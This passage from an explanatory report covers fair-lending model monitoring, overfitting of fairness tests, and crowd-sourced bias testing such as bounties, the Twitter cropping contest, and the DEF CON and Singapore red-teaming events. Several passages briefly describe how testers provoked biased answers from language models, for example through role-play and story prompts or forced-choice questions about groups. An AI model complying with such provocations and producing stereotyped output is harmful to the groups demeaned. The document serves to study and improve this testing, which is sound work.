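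The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex or age, though its method could not detect proxies formed by combinations of inputs. It found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', low enough under its rules to start a search for alternatives. The public reports omit the exact ratio to protect Upstart's commercial secrets. Interest rates also differed between groups, but by less than the monitor's threshold. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

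Relman Colfax's third report (2022), under the same title, describes how the monitor searched by trying many combinations of Upstart's inputs and training settings. It would not recommend a version that created or worsened a significant disparity for another group, or that predicted that group's risk meaningfully less well.

The monitor also had to decide how much accuracy Upstart could reasonably lose. Upstart measures accuracy by dividing its loan records into equal parts, training the model on all but one, and measuring its error on the remaining part. It does this for each part and averages the results. With five parts, the average had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential error scale. The monitor therefore presumed that a version whose average error was within 10 points of the original's would serve Upstart's business equally well.

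Two candidates stood out:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Improves to at least 0.9 |
| Number of applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% higher | 10.5% higher |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions were exactly right, and leave out good borrowers it rejected. Model 2 identified future defaulters as well as the original did. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished, so the monitor could only recommend using the same method on later versions.

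Another experiment suggested that small differences in accuracy may not last. The monitor trained two simpler models on loans from before December 2018. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse than the other on different loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had chosen the fairer model's inputs using data up to 2021, which may have helped it.

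Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including testing before every update and starting a search when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.9. It rejected the 10-point allowance, preferring to compare two versions on the same parts of the data and check whether the difference in their errors was statistically significant.

Upstart's comparison is more precise because it tests both versions on the same borrowers, as in a paired test. But even a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor warned that a lender that insisted on equal accuracy would rarely adopt a fairer version, because developers have already tuned the original for accuracy. This is less encouraging than the experiments by Hays and colleagues, who mostly used standard settings.

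A different weakness of the monitor's allowance is that it depends on how Upstart runs its accuracy test. If the test had used 15 parts instead of five, the allowance would have shrunk to about 5 points, with no change in Upstart's business. Setting the limit in money before anyone sees the candidates would be better. Another guide is Upstart's own practice. It usually replaces its model only if the new one is at least 1 error point better, so it could hardly call a smaller loss important.

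The law could support either position. Gillis and colleagues list official descriptions of an adequate alternative that range from "equally effective" to one that would "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect", and the monitor accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. Lenders' staff have similar disagreements. One person interviewed by Black and colleagues described modellers who would reject a version scoring 0.49 on a measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.5. The interviewee asked why a firm that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

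### Overfitting the test

A developer who tests many versions of a model and picks the one with the smallest measured gap can end up with a lucky result instead of a fairer model. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a hiring program, all with a true gap of 6 points between men and women. Testing each version on about 1,000 men and 1,000 women gives a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 50 results will typically be about 2.25 standard errors below the true gap, or 6 − 2.25 × 2 = 1.5 points. When that version is tested on a fresh sample, the expected result is again 6 points.

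If the versions really differ, some of the improvement will last. Suppose their true gaps vary around 6 points with a standard deviation of 1. The version with the smallest measured gap will then show a gap of about 1 point, but its true gap will be about 5, so about one point of the apparent five-point improvement is real.

The errors are independent only if the developer tests each version on different people. Most developers reuse the same file, and a file that happens to contain unusually strong female candidates makes every version look fairer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best-looking of the 50 identical versions will show a gap of about 4.6 points on average instead of 1.5, because the versions share most of their error.

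Testing every version on the same file makes it easier to tell which is fairest, but it doesn't show how large the gap between groups really is. If the file makes every gap look 2 points too small, testing another 50 versions on it won't reveal the error. Adjusting the program after each result can make the error worse, because the program is fitted more and more closely to that file.

In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall named this problem after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women, using Boston mortgage data and German loan records. They randomly split each dataset into training and test records ten times. The table shows the average gaps and the gaps from the single split that made logistic regression, a standard statistical model, look best.

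| Type of model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, one split | German loans, average | German loans, one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points | 8.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points | 8.1 points | 5.0 points |

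Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap on the mortgage data, but a developer who looked only at that one split would have chosen it as the fairest. The German result is less striking because the four averages were close. A firm could also exploit such differences deliberately.

A new population can also change which model has the smallest gap. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested the models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, the random forest had the smallest gap, at 1.0 point. In the more rural areas around Boston, its gap was 5.9 points, and the support vector machine had the smallest, at 2.7. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

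### Safeguards

Developers already check a model's accuracy on several splits of the data and calculate a margin of error. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend doing the same for gaps between groups. This check would have exposed the problem with the logistic regression in their mortgage experiment.

The final version also needs to be tested on a fresh sample. The developer can use one file to compare versions while the tester keeps another sealed. Once the developer has chosen a version, the tester runs it on the sealed file and reports the result, whatever it is. If the version fails, the developer can go back to comparing versions, but the next final test needs a sample of new people, because reusing the sealed file would gradually make it part of how the developer chooses a version.

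Limiting the number of attempts helps, but only gradually. In the example with independent errors, the best of 50 versions would show a gap of about 1.5 points, the best of 10 about 2.9, and the best of five about 3.7. Testing 50 versions on four times as many people would also raise the gap to roughly 3.7. One lender in Black and colleagues' study already limits how often its modellers can run a bias check, but it does so to stop them from working out applicants' race from the results.

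The developer should also disclose every version it tried, with its accuracy and gap. A reader who sees one version with a gap of 1.5 points and 49 others averaging about 6 will suspect that the small gap was luck. But a plaintiff could use the same record to identify fairer versions the developer rejected, which gives developers a reason to search less or keep the results secret. Developers could reduce this problem by disclosing the full list to a regulator in confidence and publishing only the number of versions and the range of results.

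A regulator can also test every firm's final version on the confidential file that Gillis and Spiess proposed. Even though the file is secret, firms that can submit many versions and see each score can still pick the one that scored best by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall note that machine-learning developers have overfitted hidden test sets before, and suggest replacing the file regularly or using several. The regulator could also limit submissions and announce only whether a version passed.

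Developers reasonably want to know the standard before they build a system, and the public wants to check that the regulator's test is sound. The regulator can meet much of both demands without revealing the current test file by publishing the measure, the tolerance, the accepted grounds for different treatment, the method of choosing people, and a practice file of the same kind. When it replaces the secret file, it can publish the old one if that would not expose anyone's private data. Until then, an independent expert could check the file for errors. Some loss of public scrutiny in the meantime seems justified to keep developers from gaming the test.

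### When to test again

A test result applies to one version, one population and one cut-off. If any of these changes, the tester should ask what needs repeating:

- **Model update:** After retraining, or a change of inputs or prompt, the tester has to run the whole test again. The developer should start a new search if the gap exceeds the tolerance.
- **New population:** A lender that expands from cities to rural areas can keep the same model, but the tester needs a new file of people from those areas.
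- **New threshold:** The tester can recalculate the selection rates from the saved scores.

Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring because some changes happen without any decision by the developer. For example, different people may start applying, or users may learn to write what the system rewards. Firms therefore need to compare the gap predicted from testing with the gap in use.

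Take the lender from the earlier example of two towns, which approves 75 per cent of people with high credit scores and 25 per cent of people with low scores. Suppose a test on 1,000 people per group predicted approval rates of 60 and 55 per cent, a gap of 5 points. Among the first 500 real applicants from each group, the rates are 65 and 45 per cent, a gap of 20 points. The standard error of the forecast is about 2.2 points and that of the observed gap about 3.1. Combining them gives

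√(2.2² + 3.1²) ≈ 3.8 points.

The gap is 15 points larger than predicted, or about 4 standard errors, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. The tester should then run the saved version on the real applicants. If it also produces a gap of 20 points, the model has not changed and the extra 15 points come from differences between the real applicants and those in the test file. In this case, 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B have high scores, compared with 70 and 60 per cent in the test file. If the saved version produces a gap of only 12 points, the other 8 come from something in the live system, such as an unreported update, a different cut-off or staff who override its decisions.

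A firm that makes this comparison every month should require stronger evidence each time than it would for a single check. It should also decide in advance how large a gap would make it suspend the system or return to an earlier version, because retraining and retesting a model can take weeks, during which the current one continues to affect applicants.

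## Whether crowd-sourced testing can verify the results

An outside tester's last step is to have other people check the result. They might repeat the test, look for failures it missed, estimate how common a failure is in ordinary use, or judge whether a particular output is discriminatory. A crowd of paid or volunteer testers is best at finding new failures, and it can also help judge whether outputs are discriminatory. It adds little by repeating a scripted test, and its reports exaggerate how common failures are unless someone controls who takes part and which cases they run.

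### Forms of crowd-sourced testing

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, compared five ways to test internet platforms for discrimination and thought the crowd-sourced audit the most promising. Researchers hire many people through a site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays workers for small online tasks. Each worker follows a script, for example by entering the same search from a different country, and sends back the results. A program with false accounts could do the same work, but Sandvig and colleagues feared that using one might break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and thought that hiring people was unlikely to break it.

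Volunteers can also test a system, either by playing a role, as secret shoppers do, or by sharing their own results. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of travellers who used Priceline, where customers named their own price for a hotel room. The travellers pooled their successful and failed bids on another site and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline showed as advice was false.

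In a prize contest, often called a bias bounty, an organisation pays outsiders for the best reports of bias, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports a search up to November 2024 that found only five such programmes, all American.

On a community panel, people from an affected group choose what to test and judge the answers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawai'i, notes that companies tend to recruit from general crowdwork sites instead, which may not produce the most useful results.

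### Repeating a published test

Repeating a test on the same cases can expose mistakes in how the tester ran the system or calculated the gap. Repeating it on new cases shows whether the gap appears with other people. Either way, the second tester needs the script, the written plan and the same version of the system.

One competent person with what the test requires can repeat a test of a retailer's CV-scoring program. A thousand volunteers submitting the same CVs would mostly get the same result. A crowd is more useful if the system treats users differently depending on their location or history, or if the developer might recognise the tester's account and give it a model that discriminates less. A developer would find it much harder to single out hundreds of ordinary accounts.

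In the best-known case, a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted on Twitter in autumn 2020 that the site's image-cropping software favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that users then tried the software on pictures of people of different races, sexes and ages. Their pictures raised a suspicion of bias, but it took a systematic test to confirm it. Twitter ran its own analysis and found a bias towards women and people with lighter skin. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the company also released the code so that others could reproduce the analysis.

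### Finding failures that the test missed

In August 2021 Twitter held the first bias contest, on the same cropping software. The software predicted which point in a picture people would look at first and cropped the picture around it. Entrants had a week to find harms beyond those in Twitter's own analysis, and had to submit code that reproduced them. Four judges scored the entries, and five winners shared $7,000.

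Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries. The first-place entrant altered faces and found that the software favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The second-place entry confirmed the age bias with group photographs, in which the software rarely chose people with white hair. Another winner found that the software favoured English over Arabic writing in memes. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, one entrant's account, describes a test for class bias that used photographs of homes and possessions at different income levels. The software favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms.

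Twitter's own researchers could have run any of these tests, but they had focused on race and gender. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that expert auditors can miss a problem because they lack the cultural knowledge to look for it. In *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), a study of investigations by users, Shen and colleagues add that some harms emerge only when people use a system in daily life. Some of these user investigations led large technology companies to change or drop an algorithm, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

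Those users were reacting to systems that were already public. A developer can get the same benefit earlier by letting people try an unreleased version on their own tasks, or by collecting examples from the current version and running them on the next one. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for collecting such examples, in which community members donate their conversations with language models and record what they wanted and whether they got it.

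People without technical training can also run a systematic search with suitable software. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool called IndieLabel and its trial on Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how the trial worked. Each of 17 participants rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale. IndieLabel used these ratings to predict how that person would rate thousands of other comments, and showed where the predictions differed from Perspective's scores. The participant then read the comments and chose examples for a report to the developer. Each audit took about half an hour.

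The participants found problems that experts had already reported, which is some evidence that the method works. They also found new problems. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Lam suggested adapting the method to a company's model for rating job applicants and offering it to users before the model launches.

Contests tend to attract a narrow group. Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even when the rules required no coding. Entrants in the US Defense Department's 2024 contest needed only a chat window, and a security professional won. He found that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

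A contest's rules also influence what people look for. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups such as transgender people. A discrimination tester could score each harm by its severity for the people affected and set aside a prize for harms to small groups.

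Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by a former organiser of the Twitter contest, has used contests to improve the tests themselves. In 2024 it gave beginners a set of prompts from an earlier public event. They had to identify which categories the set left out and, for each one, write five prompts that made a model produce harmful answers. More experienced entrants generated synthetic data to fill the gaps, or built a model to predict which prompts would cause a failure. Prizes totalled $9,900.

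Organisers can check some entries automatically. Kucenko and colleagues describe a method by Globus-Harris and colleagues in which an entrant identifies a group on which a model does badly and submits a better model for that group. The organiser runs both models on records the entrant has never seen, and pays only if the new one does better. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with an automated search did better than those that used only an automated search. The method can't detect harm to people missing from the records, such as those who never applied.

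If two crowds search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many failures both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 distinct failures, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second crowd found half of the first crowd's failures. If it also found half of all failures, the total is about 30. Together the crowds found 25, so about five remain. That is probably an underestimate, because both crowds tend to find the obvious failures first.

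### Estimating how common a failure is

Suppose the retailer is about to launch a chatbot for job seekers, and 10,000 people try it. It gives 200 of them, or 2 per cent, worse advice because of their sex. Half of those 200 report their results, but only 5 per cent of the other 9,800 do. The retailer receives 100 bad results and 490 ordinary ones, so the failure rate appears to be 17 per cent. With 100,000 users the estimate would still be 17 per cent, but its margin of error would be smaller, which would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

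Prizes make this worse by giving people a reason to keep trying until something goes wrong. Kucenko and colleagues also warn that very large rewards can attract more false reports, because more people investigate superficially. Duplicates are another problem, since fifty reports that copy a widely shared example are weaker evidence than two from people who found the failure independently.

The largest public testing event shows how little even a big crowd can reveal about how often AI models fail. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight language models, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers. Participants tried to provoke failures on 21 topics, including bias.

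OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary. The organisers found that asking a model to role-play or write a story often worked, and that ordinary users could accidentally steer a model towards biased answers by sharing their opinions. But some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete services with extra filters, and the data did not show which company's system gave each answer. An average failure rate would therefore not have described any actual product. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* notes that the organisers did not claim to have established how common the problems were.

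The organisers of the following year's event wanted major flaws in a model called OLMo rather than isolated tricks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available. A report that shows a pattern is more useful than a single bad answer, but 200 such reports still don't show how often users would encounter the flaws.

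Singapore's contest in late 2024 came closer to ordinary use. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the country's digital regulator, IMDA, describes how 54 experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes. They wrote as normal users would, first in English and then in a regional language, and flagged any answer they considered biased. Trained annotators then accepted or rejected each flag.

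| | Reports | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

A further 308 people took part online, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 reports.

IMDA calls the share of reports that annotators accepted a "success rate", but it measures how often annotators agreed with testers and leaves out every answer that nobody flagged. IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards may be weaker in regional languages. This is plausible, but different people annotated the English and regional reports, so a difference in their standards could explain part of the gap between the two. The scoring also affected the results. In the in-person contest, testers earned three points for a failure that took one prompt and one point for a failure that took three, and 86.1 per cent of the accepted reports needed only one prompt.

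Singapore repeated the contest in 2026 with over 80 participants from 14 countries, but IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that participants tested applications for leaks of private data, not for bias.

Even a crowd without these problems provides less information than its size suggests, because cases from one person tend to be alike, as CVs from one template are. One volunteer might write only about nursing jobs, and another only about engineering. Suppose 200 volunteers submit 10 pairs of questions each, and the results of any two pairs from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 2,000 pairs then carry as much information as

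2,000 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 1,050

independent ones. If the chatbot treats the two members of a pair differently in 6 per cent of cases, the margin of error on a two-point gap grows from about 1.1 points to 1.5.

| Who submits the pairs | Total pairs | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people submit 2 each | 2,000 | 1,820 |
| 200 people submit 10 each | 2,000 | 1,050 |
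| 200 people submit 50 each | 10,000 | 1,690 |
| 190 people submit 5 each and 10 people submit 105 each | 2,000 | 300 |

Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking the same people for more pairs. With this correlation, 200 volunteers could never provide more information than 2,000 independent pairs, however many they submitted. The last row is probably the most realistic for an open contest, in which a few enthusiasts submit many of the pairs. Limiting how many of each person's pairs count towards the estimate would prevent most of that loss.

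### Judging whether an output is discriminatory

Comparing a gap in selection rates with a tolerance doesn't require a crowd, but people may disagree about whether a written answer is biased.

Judging whether an output is discriminatory can require local knowledge. One tester in Singapore asked a model to write a conversation between three prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use, and to give each a suitable name. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names that match local stereotypes about each group's vices, but an outsider might see nothing wrong.

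Other reports were less convincing. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA points out that many people in India want a partner from a similar culture. Some testers forced the model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes. IMDA suspects the model sometimes chose whichever group came first. A tester could check this by reversing the order.

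The annotators found it hard to label borderline answers as either harmful or not harmful, and some would have preferred a scale. Yet they recorded only 17 of the 2,209 in-person reports as disputed. Each country had one appointed annotator for the regional languages, so there was little chance for disagreement to be recorded. IMDA says several annotators per answer would have helped.

When raters disagree, the tester should find out why before taking a majority vote. Participants in Lam and colleagues' study disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when the writer was insulting somebody, while others thought the word had no place in their community. Training the raters further wouldn't settle this, because both sides understood the comments. The developer has to choose a policy, but can do so knowing who objects.

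A majority vote can also hide the views of the people affected. Suppose an affected group makes up 10 per cent of raters. If 90 per cent of that group and 20 per cent of everyone else consider an answer demeaning, only 27 per cent of all raters object, and the answer passes. The tester should report each group's figure separately, with the number of raters in each group.

Showing raters some answers twice helps to separate carelessness from real disagreement. If raters often contradict themselves, they are probably rushing or the instructions are unclear. If each rater is consistent but they differ from one another, they probably have different standards. The judgements of a majority or an affected group can help to show that an answer puts some users at a disadvantage, but neither group can decide whether it is unlawful.

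### A design for checking a result

To check a test of the retailer's chatbot, the tester could organise the crowd as follows:

1. **Assign scripted cases at random.** The tester prepares pairs of questions based on what real job seekers ask, and software gives each volunteer ten pairs. Volunteers can't choose easy targets, and the software saves every answer, including the ordinary ones. This also reduces clustering, because each person's pairs now cover different jobs.
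2. **Include planted cases.** Some pairs of answers come from the tester, who already knows whether they are discriminatory. Suppose raters flag 80 per cent of the planted discriminatory pairs and 10 per cent of the planted harmless ones. If they flag 17 per cent of the real pairs, the corrected rate is (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 10 per cent. The correction works only if the planted pairs are about as hard to judge as the real ones.
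3. **Repeat independently.** A second group, which hasn't seen the first group's results, runs a random sample of the same pairs and some new ones. If the new pairs give a different gap, the original cases were probably unusual.
4. **Recruit the affected groups.** The tester sets a minimum number of people from each group and works with community organisations to find them. Google did something similar for tests of image generators, as Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, describe, with a round for communities in sub-Saharan Africa.
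5. **Send disputed judgements to experts.** A small panel, including somebody from the affected group and somebody who knows the law, reviews the answers on which raters disagree and gives written reasons. The report keeps the original votes alongside the panel's decision.
6. **Keep free exploration separate.** Volunteers can also ask the chatbot whatever they like. The tester turns each new failure into a scripted case for the next round, but leaves it out of the current estimate.

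The random assignment makes the result representative of the scripted questions, but not necessarily of what job seekers will ask after launch, so the tester still has to choose the questions well. When calculating the margin of error, the tester should treat each volunteer's ten pairs as a cluster, because some volunteers will judge more strictly than others.

### Obstacles before release

If a company worries that hundreds of volunteers would leak details of an unreleased system, it can start with a dozen people under a confidentiality agreement, then invite a few hundred to use a trial version through a website that reveals neither the code nor the model's name. Singapore's organisers hid each model's identity behind a codename, which also stopped testers from favouring a developer. Waiting until everything is public may make testing less effective. MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming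 for Public Interest AI* summarises research by the institute Data & Society and a partner, who concluded that adversarial testing can be more effective while a system is still in development.

Testers' confidentiality agreements should expire. Kucenko and colleagues note that some testers will refuse an agreement that lets the company control what the public hears. Twitter let entrants publish their findings after a set time without asking permission. A developer could likewise let testers publish after launch or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes first.

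Volunteers also need legal protection. The legal risk that worried Sandvig and colleagues in 2014 has fallen in the United States. Sandvig and other researchers sued, and in 2020 a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

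These changes help people who test public websites more than those who test unreleased systems. Under *Van Buren*, it matters whether a part of a computer is off limits to the user, and most of an unreleased system is off limits to outsiders. A company could also sue for breach of contract or close a volunteer's account. The developer should therefore specify in writing what volunteers may do, and promise not to sue, report or ban anyone who follows the rules in good faith. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, that company has to make the same promise.

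Pay is easier to arrange. About 25 entrants in Twitter's contest received nothing, and AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticised the prizes as small and the algorithm Twitter had opened as relatively unimportant. Prizes suit a search for unusual failures, but people who run scripted cases should receive an hourly rate whatever they find, so that they have no reason to exaggerate. Paying 200 people $20 each for an hour's work would cost $4,000, less than Twitter's prize fund. Recruitment, annotation and expert review would add to that cost, and IMDA found annotation the hardest part of its project.

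Some volunteers will see insults aimed at people like themselves. Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on bias contests where queer participants raised this risk and the risk that taking part could reveal their sexuality. Organisers can warn volunteers what to expect, blur images until a volunteer chooses to view them, limit the length of sessions and offer support afterwards. Volunteers should be able to skip any case without losing pay. Organisers can store volunteers' protected characteristics separately from their names, and give the developer only totals for groups too large for anyone to identify a member.

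Humane Intelligence left the beginners' level out of its contest on extremist propaganda because of the subject. Leaving it out protects inexperienced people, but it can also exclude those who know the insults best. A tester could let them help in other ways, such as explaining coded terms or reviewing written descriptions of the images.
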